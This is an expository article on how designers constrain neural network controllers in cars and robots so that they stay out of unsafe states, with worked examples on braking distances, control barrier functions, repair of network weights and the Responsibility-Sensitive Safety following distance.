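# Constraining neural network controllers to avoid unsafe states, and why a controller may be barred from following its reference

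## Why a controller may be forbidden to follow its reference

A neural network controller operates a physical system. It receives measurements, such as a car's position and speed, and computes an action, such as how hard to brake. Engineers use these controllers in robots and vehicles, mostly where the right action is hard to express as a formula or takes too long to calculate exactly. They train the network to follow a reference, which may be a target speed, a planned path or an expert's recorded actions. In some states, following the reference would lead to harm, so designers forbid the network to follow it there and accept that the system does its task less well.

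Such a prohibition requires a gap between the network's output and the reference, even though the network was trained to make that gap as small as possible.

### The system, the network and the loop between them

Control theory describes a system at any moment by its state, a list of numbers such as position, heading and speed. For a small wheeled robot the state can consist of two position coordinates and a heading, and the available actions are a forward speed and a turning rate. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, write the motion of a system as a rule that advances in steps:

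xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ, wₖ)

Here xₖ is the state at step k, uₖ is the action, and wₖ is a disturbance such as a gust of wind. The function f describes the physics. A feedback controller, which machine-learning researchers call a policy, is a second function, uₖ = π(xₖ, rₖ), that computes the action from the current state and a reference signal rₖ. The two functions form a closed loop, in which each action changes the state and the new state helps determine the next action. A mistake in one action therefore affects later steps too, because it changes the state they start from.

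When π is a neural network, it computes in layers. Each layer multiplies the list of numbers a from the previous layer by a matrix of weights W, adds a list of biases b, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to every entry. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, R(z) = max{0, z}, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Layer l then computes aˡ = R(Wˡaˡ⁻¹ + bˡ), except that the last layer omits the ReLU so that the outputs can be negative. *Local Repair of Neural Networks Using Optimization* (Majd, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) uses a network of this type to drive a simulated wheeled robot to a goal. The network has three inputs, two hidden layers of ten units each and two outputs, for a total of 172 weights and biases. None of these numbers individually represents the goal or a wall, so a designer cannot add a prohibition by finding the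 right number and changing it.

The weights come from training, and there are two main ways to train a controller. Imitation learning starts from recorded pairs, each consisting of a state and the action that an expert took in it. The expert may be a person. It may also be a model predictive controller, a program that plans a short stretch of the future at every step, carries out the first action of the plan and then plans again. Such planning is slow, and a network that imitates the planner produces its answer much faster. In the simplest form of imitation, behaviour cloning, the training procedure adjusts the weights θ to shrink the average squared gap between the network's action and the expert's. Cao and Borrelli (2026), in *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*, write this loss as

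J(θ) = (1/2N) Σᵢ ‖πθ(xᵢ) − ūᵢ‖²

where ūᵢ is the expert's action in state xᵢ and N is the number of recorded pairs. Nothing in J depends on where the action leads. Two errors of equal size count the same, even if one of them sends the car toward a wall and the other away from it.

Reinforcement learning needs no expert. The network tries out actions, usually in simulation, and training adjusts its weights to favor actions that earn more numerical reward over time. Schoellig and colleagues give the example of a cart that has to balance a pole. The reward is highest when the pole is upright and turning slowly and the cart is near the middle of its track. A designer can lower the reward for dangerous states, which discourages the controller from entering them but does not guarantee that it will avoid them after training.

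### Two things called a reference

The word "reference" has two meanings in this field. The reference signal is what the whole system should track, either a setpoint, such as a cruising speed of 30 m/s, or a trajectory. The reference action is what the original or expert controller would do in a given state, such as accelerate at 2 m/s². Reference actions recorded as training data are also called target values. A controller trained by reinforcement learning has no recorded targets, but when someone wants to constrain it, its reference action is whatever the unconstrained network would have done.

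*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) uses a tracking cost for model predictive control that sums two penalties, one on the distance between the state and a reference state and one on the distance between the action and a reference action. A prohibition can apply to either reference. For example, one can lower the cruising speed from 30 m/s to 20 m/s and leave the controller alone, or keep the cruising speed and block the acceleration.

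Majd and colleagues start with a trained network and impose a predicate, a condition on the network's output that is either true or false, for a chosen set of input states. In a procedure called repair, they then search for new weights that satisfy the predicate while keeping the network accurate on its original data. They remark that the predicate may be incompatible with the target values, since for some states it may bound the output so that the network cannot produce the recorded action. They call this natural in many applications and give safety as an example: in an unsafe set of input states, "we may not allow a NN controller to follow its original control reference".

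If the target value for some state lies outside the actions that the predicate allows there, the network's error in that state can't fall below the distance from the target to the nearest allowed action, however much it is trained. In one experiment, Majd and colleagues trained a small network to rotate points in the plane by 45 degrees, then required all its outputs to lie inside a fixed quadrilateral. After the repair, the error was lower for points whose correct image lay inside the quadrilateral than for points whose correct image lay outside it. A network that complies with the constraint scores worse against the old targets than the one it replaced, so the average error over all states is a poor guide to whether a repair went well.

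### When the target or the route is unsafe

A target value can be unacceptable for several reasons. The target may be a state the system must not enter, or the path to it may pass through such a state. An action may be harmless at first but make later harm unavoidable. The network may also output the wrong action because its training data included too few examples of the system's current state.

The unsafe set is the set of states the system must never enter. Designers commonly describe it with a function c of the state that is negative inside the set and zero or positive elsewhere. For an obstacle, c can be the distance between the vehicle and the obstacle minus a safety margin, as in Derajić. When c = 0, the vehicle is still that margin away from the obstacle.

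The simplest conflict occurs when the reference signal points into this set. For example, a robot arm might share a bench with a worker whose space begins where one coordinate exceeds 0.5. If the arm's setpoint is 0.6, it must stop at 0.5 and stay there, leaving a permanent error of 0.1. Majd and colleagues used this bound in an experiment with a six-joint industrial arm. Their network computed the position of the arm's hand from the joint angles, and the repair kept that computed position at or below 0.5. The experiment shows how an unreachable target affects a network's accuracy, but it is weaker evidence about safety, because the network only predicted the hand's position and bounding that prediction does not restrict where a real arm moves.

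In other cases the goal is safe but the route to it is not. The wheeled robot mentioned above had to reach a small disc around the origin of its map, starting from a square whose coordinates ran from −5 to −3. Majd and colleagues then made another disc, of radius 0.2 and centred at (−1.5, −3), an obstacle, well clear of the goal. A forward speed that was right in open space became wrong when the robot was close to the obstacle and heading into it. The repaired controller moved and turned more slowly near the obstacle, but farther away its behaviour converged to that of the original, so the robot could still follow its reference over most of the map.

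### Actions that are harmless now and fatal later

Avoiding the unsafe set one step at a time is not enough, because a system that has not yet failed may already be unable to avoid failing (*Safe Value Functions*, 2021). A controller constrained only to stay out of the unsafe set will eventually reach such a state and have no action that satisfies the constraint.

The losing set consists of every state from which no sequence of actions can keep the system out of the unsafe set, including the unsafe states themselves. One can build it backwards by starting with the unsafe set and repeatedly adding every state from which all available actions lead into the set built so far, until no new state qualifies.

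A safe set is the counterpart: a set of allowed states in each of which some available action keeps the system inside the set. The largest safe set is everything outside the losing set. Cao and Borrelli define it, for a system that moves in steps, as the largest set K that satisfies

K = {x allowed : there is an available action u with f(x, u) in K}

K appears on both sides of the equation, so a state belongs to K only if it has a successor in K. That successor must also have a successor in K, and so on indefinitely, which extends the one-step condition to the whole future.

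The literature has several names for these sets. Cao and Borrelli call the largest safe set the maximal control invariant set, and Derajić calls it the maximal safe set. In *Safe Value Functions* it is the viability kernel, a term from viability theory that Derajić mentions as an equivalent. Roboticists call losing states inevitable collision states. In *Safe Low-Altitude Navigation in Steep Terrain with Fixed-Wing Aerial Vehicles* (2024), a state is of this type if every path the vehicle can fly from it eventually passes through a forbidden state. These paths have unlimited length, which matters for an aeroplane in a valley because, unlike a car, it cannot make itself safe by stopping and must always have somewhere left to fly.

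Derajić works out the simplest example, a vehicle moving along a line toward a wall that can change its speed at a rate of at most ū. At speed v, it needs a distance of v²/(2ū) to stop. The largest safe set therefore contains every state in front of the wall in which the vehicle is standing still or moving away, and every state in which it is approaching the wall with at least v²/(2ū) of distance left.

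Suppose a car travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and can brake at 5 m/s², so its stopping distance is 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 m. It is 42 m from a stationary obstacle, and its controller picks a new acceleration every 0.1 s. If the car holds its speed for one step, it covers 2 m and has exactly 40 m left. If it brakes fully from then on, it stops just at the obstacle.

Suppose instead that the reference action is a gentle acceleration of 2 m/s², because the driver has set a higher cruising speed. In 0.1 s the car covers 2.01 m and reaches 20.2 m/s. It has 39.99 m left but now needs 20.2²/10 = 40.8 m to stop. The car is about 0.8 m short, so it is in the losing set, and no later action can prevent a collision. The controller must therefore not accelerate, even though the obstacle is still 42 m away.

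Even with the brakes fully on, the car hits the obstacle at 2.9 m/s, about 3.5 s and 35 control steps after the wrong action. At each of those steps, the controller takes the best action available. In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) argue against the most obvious remedy, suppressing any action whose next state is unsafe, because the action that caused the violation may have come many steps earlier. In the car example, a check that looks only one step ahead would let the car hold 20 m/s until it was about 2 m from the obstacle, where full braking would lower the impact speed only to 19.5 m/s.

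The same arithmetic gives the range of accelerations that remain open at each distance:

| Distance to the obstacle, at 20 m/s | Accelerations that keep the car in the largest safe set |
|---|---|
| 43 m | −5 to +2.4 m/s² |
| 42 m | −5 to 0 m/s² |
| 41 m | −5 to −2.5 m/s² |
| 40 m | −5 m/s² only |
| under 40 m | none |

The reference action of +2 m/s² is acceptable at 43 m but not one metre later, so the prohibition applies to an action in a particular state. It tightens gradually over about three metres of road, from a mild limit on the accelerator to a single permitted action.

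These figures depend on how the car is modelled. If the road is wet and the brakes deliver only 4 m/s², the stopping distance from 20 m/s is 50 m, and the car at 42 m could not have stopped in time whatever the controller did. Derajić allows for such uncertainty with a stricter definition, under which a state is safe only if the controller can respond successfully to every disturbance in a given range. The resulting set of safe states is usually smaller than the original set and never larger.

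A designer also doesn't have to use the largest safe set. The states from which the car could stop by braking at only 3 m/s² also form a safe set, since braking at that rate keeps the car inside it. At 20 m/s, the car would need 67 m to stop at that rate, so a controller confined to this set would have to begin braking much earlier than necessary. Designers often settle for a smaller safe set like this one because the exact losing set is hard to obtain. As Kresse and colleagues note, computing it can be intractable, and no algorithm can do it in every case for sufficiently general systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switching.

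### What the training data leave out

The network's imitation of the reference can also be at fault. Majd and colleagues attribute unsafe behaviour in learned controllers to sparse training data, because where the network has seen few samples, its output can be far from anything the expert would have done.

In a closed loop, small errors lead the system into states that its training data doesn't cover. Suppose an expert driver never strays more than 10 cm from the middle of the lane, and a network imitates the driver with a heading error of half a degree. At 20 m/s the car drifts 17 cm sideways within a second. The recording contains no example of a car that far from the middle, so the network's next action is likely to be worse, and the drift continues. *Stability-Aware Imitation Learning from Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Vehicle Lateral Control* (2026) describes this mechanism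 for steering, where each mismatch disturbs the next state and the deviations accumulate even though each error is small. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, concludes that a low imitation error does not guarantee success once the controller acts on its own. A slightly misaligned grasp, for example, is enough to show a robot views that no demonstration contained.

*Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed* (Lippi, 2026) describes the difficulty more generally. When a network trained offline acts, it changes the distribution of states on which its training relied. In Lippi's experiments on a Duffing oscillator, a standard nonlinear test system, networks with frozen weights diverged from the desired trajectory, while networks that kept learning within set bounds did much better. Results from one oscillator are limited evidence about cars or robots, though the mechanism does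 not depend on the oscillator.

Sparse training data are a reason to bound the network's output whatever the recording contains, and they can also be a reason to forbid reference actions that would be safe if the network reproduced them perfectly. In the braking example, holding the speed at a distance of 42 m leaves no margin. If the car is 10 cm closer than the sensor reports, or the network accelerates even slightly, the car can no longer stop in time. A cautious designer would forbid that action too. An expert who works close to the limit, such as a racing driver, supplies many such targets.

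The expert may also be wrong. Cao and Borrelli assume that in every recorded state the system can still be kept safe, but not that the recorded action will keep it safe. In their simulated car racing, a network trained by imitation alone violated the constraints in 15% of episodes.

Some hazards are missing from the data because they did not exist when the data were recorded. The disc in front of the wheeled robot was one such hazard, since the expert that supplied the target values steered to the goal on an empty map. *Safe Real-Time Policy Steering via Noise-Space Trajectory Optimization* (Chen, Ruan and Kingston, 2026) studies robots that learned from demonstrations to push a block or pick up a can. At deployment the robots face new demands, such as avoiding an obstacle on the way or holding the gripper at a fixed angle. Better imitation would not help, because a network that reproduced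 the demonstrations without error would still hit the new obstacle whenever the demonstrated route led through it.

*ASAP* (2026) also tests constraints that appear only after training. In one test, a simulated robot trained to hop forward has to keep its torso below a height limit that represents an overhead obstacle. Hopping forward requires height, so the limit conflicts with the motion the robot was trained to produce, and meeting it can reduce performance. Two circular obstacles in a navigation test interfere less with the task, because they narrow the free space without blocking the path. How much a late constraint reduces performance depends on how many ways of doing the task it leaves open, which is hard to tell from the size of the forbidden region alone.

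### "Never" and "eventually"

All these cases involve two kinds of requirement, safety and liveness. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces the distinction to the computer scientist Leslie Lamport, who introduced it in 1977 for proving properties of programs. A safety property requires that bad things do not happen, and a liveness property requires that good things eventually happen. In control, the typical safety property is that the state never leaves a given set, and the typical liveness property is that it converges to a goal. *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (2024) combines the two in a reach-while-avoid task, in which every trajectory must always stay out of the unsafe states and eventually enter the goal region.

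A "never" requirement is violated at a definite moment, and nothing afterwards can undo the violation. An "eventually" requirement has no such moment, because a robot may still reach its goal however long it has waited. This difference is the main argument for giving "never" priority when one action cannot satisfy both. A car that is kept from accelerating loses some time but can still reach its destination, whereas it cannot undo a collision.

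Each requirement is easy to satisfy alone. A parked car never hits anything, and a car that ignores obstacles takes the shortest route to its destination. A controller meets the "eventually" requirement by following its reference, so any rule that enforces the "never" requirement must sometimes stop it from doing so. The priority is less obvious when there is a deadline. "Reach the runway before the fuel runs out" fails at a definite moment, so it is itself a safety property. Two safety properties can conflict, and the asymmetry between "never" and "eventually" then doesn't determine which should take priority.

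Adaptive cruise control shows the ordinary case, in which the conflict is temporary. The driver sets a speed, and the car must also keep a minimum time gap to the vehicle in front. Behind a slower vehicle, the car cannot do both, so it has to stay below the set speed. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) treats the set speed as a goal to converge to and the time gap as a condition to enforce through a barrier function, a function of the state that limits which actions are allowed. When the vehicle in front speeds up or leaves the lane, the conflict ends, and the controller raises the speed without further instruction. By contrast, the robot arm with its setpoint in the worker's space will miss its target for as long as that space stays where it is.

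Majd and colleagues put safety ahead of progress toward the goal in the conditions they set for their wheeled robot. One condition kept the robot out of the obstacle, and another required that it never move away from the goal. They gave the goal condition, but not the obstacle condition, a slack variable, an adjustable allowance that let the robot break the condition by the smallest amount necessary wherever the two conflicted.

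## Writing the forbidden region as a predicate

The rule "stay out of the disc" has to become a formula before anyone can repair a network to obey it or check it while the robot drives. Designers start from a safety function, which is negative exactly on the unsafe set. For the wheeled robot's obstacle, Majd and colleagues used the squared distance to the centre minus the squared radius:

h(x, y, θ) = (x + 1.5)² + (y + 3)² − 0.2²

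At the point (−2, −3) the robot is 0.5 from the centre, so h = 0.25 − 0.04 = 0.21. The condition h ≥ 0 is a state predicate, true in some states and false in others. With several obstacles, the robot is safe only if every obstacle's function is nonnegative, so a designer can combine the functions by taking their minimum. If satisfying either of two conditions is enough, the designer can take the maximum instead.

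A state predicate doesn't constrain a network by itself, because a network outputs actions, not states. Constraining the network requires an output predicate, which is a condition on the output y in a given input state. Sometimes a designer can write one directly.

### Bounds, rates and if-then rules

*Safe Robot Learning in Assistive Devices through Neural Network Repair* (Majd, Clark and colleagues, 2023) studies a neural network that helps control a powered lower-leg prosthesis. The network reads the angles and angular velocities of the upper and lower leg and outputs an ankle angle, which a simpler controller in the device tracks. The paper imposes three kinds of constraint on the ankle angle.

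A global constraint sets the same bounds on the output for every input. In the walking tests, the ankle angle had to stay between −14 and 24 degrees because a sudden large value could upset the wearer's balance or drive the mechanism into its hard stops.

An input-output constraint makes the permitted output depend on the input. Majd and colleagues wanted to limit how fast the ankle command could change, |α(t) − α(t−1)| ≤ Δ, where α(t) is the command at step t. A predicate can only refer to quantities that the network receives or produces, and the original network did not receive its previous command. They therefore added the last ten commands to the network's inputs and retrained it.

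A conditional constraint applies only in part of the input space. For example, a doctor may want a patient to avoid combinations of joint angles that could damage the joint over time. If the thigh angle is between −2 and −0.5 degrees, the ankle angle must be at most 1 degree or at least 3 degrees. A reference action of 2 degrees is therefore forbidden when the thigh is at −1 degree but acceptable when the thigh is at 0.

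The last rule contains an "or", and the angles it permits form two separate ranges. An optimizer can handle this with a switch φ that takes only the values 0 and 1, and a large constant M:

α ≤ 1 + M(1 − φ) and α ≥ 3 − Mφ

When φ = 1, the first inequality enforces the lower range and the second is too loose to have any effect. When φ = 0, their roles swap.

### Why linear inequalities

All of these conditions are linear in the output, or become linear once the switches are in place. Majd and colleagues explicitly assume this in their 2021 method. A ReLU network is linear apart from the on-or-off choice at each unit, and the same kind of switch can represent that choice. If the predicate is linear too, the search for new weights in one layer becomes a mixed-integer quadratic program, which minimizes a squared error under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to 0 or 1. Solvers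 can find the best solution and prove that it is the best, but the time they need can grow steeply with the number of switches.

A designer can often approximate a curved limit with straight lines. Suppose a motor's limit is v² + ω² ≤ 1, where v is forward speed and ω is turning rate. A regular octagon inscribed in that circle can be written as eight linear inequalities and covers 90% of the permitted area. Every action inside the octagon satisfies the original limit, but some safe actions outside it are forbidden.

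### From a forbidden state to a forbidden action

For an obstacle, nobody can list the acceptable speeds by hand, because they depend on where the robot is and where it is heading. The barrier condition derives them from h. It limits how fast h may fall:

dh/dt + γh ≥ 0

The designer chooses the gain γ, which must be positive. Far from the obstacle, h is large and may fall quickly. As h approaches zero, the permitted rate of decrease shrinks, and at h = 0, h may not decrease at all. If the condition holds at every moment, h at time t is at least h(0)e^(−γt), which stays positive if h(0) is positive. More general versions replace γh with α(h), where α is any strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0.

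The action enters through dh/dt. The wheeled robot moves according to dx/dt = v cos θ, dy/dt = v sin θ and dθ/dt = ω, so the chain rule gives

dh/dt = 2[(x + 1.5) cos θ + (y + 3) sin θ] v

and the output predicate is

2[(x + 1.5) cos θ + (y + 3) sin θ] v + γh ≥ 0

For a fixed state, everything except v is a known number, so the predicate is linear in the action even though h is a curved function of position. When Majd and colleagues repaired their network, they imposed this predicate on its output.

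At (−2, −3) with heading 0, the robot points straight at the centre of the disc. The bracket equals −0.5, and with γ = 1 the predicate becomes −v + 0.21 ≥ 0, so forward speed may not exceed 0.21. This rules out a reference speed of 1. If the robot faces the opposite way, the predicate is v + 0.21 ≥ 0, which permits every forward speed and limits only reversing.

The gain decides how early the prohibition starts. For a robot driving straight at the centre, the highest permitted speeds are:

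| Distance to the centre | h | Speed limit, γ = 1 | Speed limit, γ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 3.96 | 0.99 | 4.95 |
| 1.0 | 0.96 | 0.48 | 2.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 1.05 |
| 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| 0.2 (edge) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot stays out of the disc in both columns. With γ = 1, the reference speed of 1 is forbidden at distances below about 2.02, and with γ = 5, below 0.48. A high gain lets the robot follow the reference for longer but requires harder braking later and leaves less room for error.

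Real controllers act in steps, and between two steps h can fall further than the condition allows. Schoellig and colleagues give a version for systems that move in steps, in which h may fall by at most α(h) over each step, where α(h) ≤ h. This version is generally no longer linear in the action. With steps of 0.1 s and α(h) = 0.1h, the robot at (−2, −3) satisfies it at any speed up to 0.215. The robot also satisfies it at any speed above 9.8, because it would then pass through the disc and land on the far side within one step, and the condition does not restrict h during the step.

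### When the distance alone is not enough

The wheeled robot's action is its speed, so in this model it can stop instantly, and the losing set is no larger than the disc. A car's action is its acceleration. If h is the distance to a stationary obstacle, then dh/dt = −v, which doesn't include the acceleration. *Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree* (2019) uses a car-following example to show that the barrier condition then contains no action, so the controller can't use it to choose one.

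One remedy is to replace the distance with a function that describes the losing set. *Reachability Barrier Networks* (Kim, Sharpless and colleagues, 2025) starts from a function l that is negative on the unsafe set and uses it to define a value function V. For each state, V is the smallest value l takes along the future trajectory when the controller keeps that minimum as high as possible. V is therefore negative exactly on the losing set.

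For the car in the previous section, which can brake at 5 m/s², V is the distance left over after full braking, d − v²/10. At 42 m and 20 m/s it is 2 m. The speed now appears in the function, so the acceleration u appears in its rate of change, and the barrier condition works out to

u ≤ −5 + 5γV/v

With γ = 10 per second, the limit is 0 m/s² at 42 m and −2.5 m/s² at 41 m, matching the step-by-step calculation for a controller that acts every 0.1 s. With γ = 1 per second, the car has to start slowing down at 60 m.

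*Maximal Controlled Invariant-MPC* (2026) applies the same idea to a robot that moves in a plane, controls its acceleration and must avoid a disc of radius 1 m. Its barrier function is the distance to the disc minus v²/(2aₘ), where aₘ is the robot's maximum braking deceleration. The forbidden disc grows with the robot's speed. If aₘ is 2 m/s², a robot moving at 2 m/s must treat the radius as 2 m. The formula doesn't depend on heading, so it also restricts a robot that is driving away from the obstacle or past it.

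### Getting the steering back

The turning rate ω doesn't appear in the wheeled robot's predicate because h depends only on position, and turning on the spot doesn't change the position. The predicate can therefore slow the robot down but cannot make it steer. If the reference controller keeps aiming at the centre of the disc, the robot creeps toward the edge and never gets around the disc.

The condition is also stricter than necessary for a robot that will miss the obstacle. At (−2, −3) with a heading of 30 degrees, a straight path clears the disc by 0.05, but with γ = 1 the condition still limits the robot's speed to 0.24.

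*Control Barrier Functions for Systems with Multiple Control Inputs* (Xiao, Cassandras and colleagues, 2022) describes the same problem for a robot controlled by a driving force and an angular acceleration. The force first appears in the second derivative of the distance, and the angular acceleration in the third. If the designer stops differentiating as soon as either action appears, the robot can avoid obstacles only by braking. When the brakes are weak, there may then be no permitted action, even though swerving would have worked.

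Higher-order barrier conditions continue differentiating until the missing action appears. The first step defines a new function, ψ₁ = dh/dt + k₁h, where k₁ is a gain. Keeping ψ₁ nonnegative keeps h nonnegative, by the argument above. The second step applies the barrier condition to ψ₁ itself:

dψ₁/dt + k₂ψ₁ ≥ 0

This contains the second derivative of h, and the turning rate appears there because a change of heading changes the direction of the velocity. Liu, Xiao and Belta (2025), in *Safety-Critical Control with Guaranteed Lipschitz Continuity via Filtered Control Barrier Functions*, work it out for a robot with constant speed v and an obstacle centred at (xₒ, yₒ):

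[2(y − yₒ)v cos θ − 2(x − xₒ)v sin θ] ω + 2v² + (k₁ + k₂) dh/dt + k₁k₂h ≥ 0

With a constant speed of 0.5 and both gains equal to 3, the condition at (−2, −3) with a heading of 30 degrees is 0.25ω − 0.21 ≥ 0. The robot must therefore turn away from the disc at 0.83 radians per second or faster, so it may not follow a reference action of driving straight on.

The method fails at heading 0, where the factor in front of ω is zero and the rest of the expression is −0.61, so no turning rate satisfies the condition. The robot could escape equally well by turning left or right, but at that instant a small turn either way doesn't change how fast it is approaching. Near that heading the required turning rate becomes very large, and at 10 degrees it is already 6.5 radians per second. Liu and colleagues point out that such abrupt changes in the action can break the assumptions behind the safety proof,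 and they add a filter that limits how quickly the action may vary. Choosing a different function doesn't always help. *A model-free approach to control barrier functions for higher-order systems* (2026) constructs a system for which no function that keeps the output within the desired margin meets the higher-order definition.

Fixing the speed, as *LQR-CBF-RRT* (2023) also does, lets the controller steer but not brake. To allow both, *Robust Control Barrier Function Design for High Relative Degree Systems* (2024) makes the speed part of the state and the acceleration an action, so that acceleration and turning rate both appear in the second derivative. Xiao and colleagues similarly make the driving force part of the state and its rate of change the new action. Another option is to make the forbidden region depend on heading from the start. *Control Barrier Functions via Minkowski Operations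 for Safe Navigation among Polytopic Sets* (2025) does this by accounting for the robot's shape. A long robot can touch a wall by turning, so the set of colliding states depends on heading, and the turning rate appears in the ordinary first-order condition.

### The safe following distance

Car makers have a forbidden region of their own in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules from the driver-assistance company Mobileye. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios* defines a following distance as safe if the rear car avoids a collision even when the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The definition assumes that the rear car accelerates at its maximum rate during its response time and then brakes only moderately. *Critical concrete scenario generation using scenario-based falsification* (2022) writes the minimum distance out:

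d_min = v_r ρ + ½ a_acc ρ² + (v_r + ρ a_acc)² / (2b_min) − v_f² / (2b_max)

v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, a_acc is the rear car's maximum acceleration, b_min is the braking the rear car can be relied on to apply, and b_max is the front car's hardest braking. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it reacts, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance. If the result is negative, *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) sets it to zero.

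Mobileye leaves the parameter values to industry and regulators, so the following numbers are only illustrative. Both cars drive at 20 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, a_acc = 2 m/s², b_min = 5 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². Then

d_min = 10 + 0.25 + 44.1 − 25 = 29.35 m

A response time of 1 s raises this to 44.4 m. With no response time and a stationary car in front, the formula reduces to v²/(2b_min) = 40 m, the stopping distance from the earlier example. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) explains that the response time is necessary because without it, a car would have to react faster than any real car can.

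The safety function is the actual gap minus d_min, and the output predicate is an if-then rule. As *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) summarizes it, the car may choose any acceleration within its physical limits if it is at a safe distance, and otherwise must carry out a fixed response. Here that response is to brake until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped, according to Mobileye's *responsibility sensitive safety* page. The full rule also contains an "or", because two cars are in a dangerous situation only if they are too close both along the road and across it. A car may therefore drive right beside another in the next lane.

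The formula compares only where the two cars stop, which is not always sufficient. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) notes that a rear car with better brakes could in theory be "ahead" of the front car for part of the manoeuvre and still stop behind it. For example, suppose the rear car drives at 25 m/s and brakes at 8 m/s², while the front car drives at 20 m/s and brakes at 5 m/s². With a response time of 0.5 s and no acceleration, the formula gives a gap of 11.6 m. From that gap, the cars collide about 2 s after the rear car begins to brake. A designer has to check the gap throughout the manoeuvre as well as at its end.

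### Rules that are not simply "never"

So far every rule has had the form "never enter this set". Temporal logic can express richer rules by adding operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary predicates. "Always h ≥ 0" is a rule of the earlier form. No predicate on position can express "whenever the robot enters the crossing, it leaves within 10 seconds", because a robot standing in the crossing may or may not have broken the rule. Adding a timer to the state solves this particular problem. The unsafe set is then all states in which the robot is in the crossing and the timer exceeds 10 seconds, and the methods above apply again, though the state is larger.

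A requirement that the controller "never" enter the unsafe set must also specify how uncertainty is treated. Schoellig and colleagues distinguish robust guarantees, which hold for every disturbance in a given range, from probabilistic ones. A robust guarantee is meaningless if the disturbance has no upper bound, as with measurement noise that is usually small but occasionally huge. A probabilistic guarantee can handle such noise, but the period it covers matters a great deal. If a controller has a 0.1% chance of entering the unsafe set at each step, independently of the other steps, it has a 63% chance of entering it at least once in 1,000 steps, or 100 seconds of driving at ten steps per second.

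Reinforcement learning often uses a still weaker rule, a limit on expected cost. The designer assigns a cost c to unsafe states and requires the expected total, E[Σ c(xₖ, uₖ)], to be at most d. Suppose each step in the unsafe set costs 1 and the limit is 0.1. A controller that spends ten steps there in one run out of 100 meets the limit exactly, and so does one that spends a single step there in one run out of ten, although the second enters the unsafe set in ten times as many runs. Limiting expected cost suits harm that adds up, such as wear or energy use. For a collision, where the first unsafe step does the damage, it is a poor substitute for limiting the probability of ever entering the set. However, a learning algorithm can estimate expected cost from sample runs, so it can train under this limit without a model of the system.

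### When nobody can write the formula

Some prohibitions are hard to write as a function even though they are easy to state. An off-road vehicle should avoid terrain that would tip it over, but whether it tips depends on slope, speed, soil and load together. Inverse constraint learning tries to infer the constraint from the behaviour of an expert who respects it. If the expert didn't take a route that would have served their purpose better, something on that route is probably forbidden. An early method, *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018), divided the space into cells and searched for a way to label them safe or unsafe so that every cell on a demonstrated path was safe and every path inferred to be unsafe contained at least one unsafe cell.

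Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) proved in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that, under ideal conditions, these methods recover the losing set rather than the unsafe set (such as the location of a tree). A successful expert never enters the losing set, because a crash would follow. An expert who avoids only the tree therefore produces the same demonstrations as one who avoids the whole losing set, and no algorithm can tell the two apart from safe demonstrations alone.

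The test used two simulated cars and a circular obstacle of radius 1. One car could vary its speed and turning rate between −1.5 and 1.5, and the other only between −0.7 and 0.7. The learner received about 200 demonstrations but no information about the obstacle. For both cars, the learned constraint resembled the losing set that a numerical solver had computed on a grid. The agile car's losing set was close to the obstacle itself, which may explain why earlier work, mostly on agile systems, had missed the distinction between the two.

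The proof assumes that the expert visits every safe state with some probability. Real demonstrations miss some safe states, which can then look forbidden. Qadri and colleagues attribute the errors in their experiment to this lack of coverage.

A designer who learns the losing set from demonstrations doesn't have to compute it, but the learned set holds only for the system that produced the demonstrations. Suppose truck drivers who can brake at 4 m/s² demonstrate how to approach an obstacle. The learned constraint would keep a truck traveling at 20 m/s at least 50 m from the obstacle. A car that brakes at 5 m/s² can stop in 40 m, so the same constraint would keep it off 10 m of road it could safely use. A truck that relied on the car's 40 m limit could not stop in time. Qadri and colleagues suggest collecting demonstrations from several systems and forbidding only the states that all the learned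 constraints forbid, which should come closer to the unsafe set. A designer could then compute the losing set for each vehicle from that estimate.

When a person or a vision-language model labels pictures of a robot's workspace as acceptable or unacceptable, the labels record harm that is visible in the picture, such as a spilled cup. A classifier trained on these labels approximates the unsafe set, but someone still has to work out the losing set. A single picture isn't enough for that because it doesn't show speed. A car 42 m from an obstacle looks the same at 5 m/s, when it needs 2.5 m to stop, as it does at 25 m/s, when it needs 62.5 m. A verbal instruction such as "Keep away from the stove" names an object but doesn't give the numerical distance that the predicate needs.

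### Margins for error

All these formulas assume that the measured state and the system model are exact. To allow for errors, designers enlarge the forbidden region. If the wheeled robot's measured position can be off by up to 0.05, keeping that position outside a disc of radius 0.25 keeps the true position outside the real disc of radius 0.2. At (−2, −3), h falls from 0.21 to 0.19, and with γ = 1 the speed limit for a robot heading straight at the obstacle falls by the same amount.

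Errors in the model require a change to the barrier condition itself. Suppose wheel slip can add up to 0.05 to the robot's commanded velocity in any direction. In the worst case, the slip lowers h at a rate of 0.05 at this point, so the designer subtracts 0.05 from the left side of the condition. Together, the two margins reduce the speed limit to 0.14, a third less than before. At the edge of the enlarged disc, the speed limit is −0.05, so the robot has to back away as fast as it might be slipping forward. The same calculation covers an obstacle that drifts at up to 0.05, and *Robust Control Barrier Function Design for High Relative Degree Systems* treats a moving obstacle's unknown velocity as a disturbance in this way.

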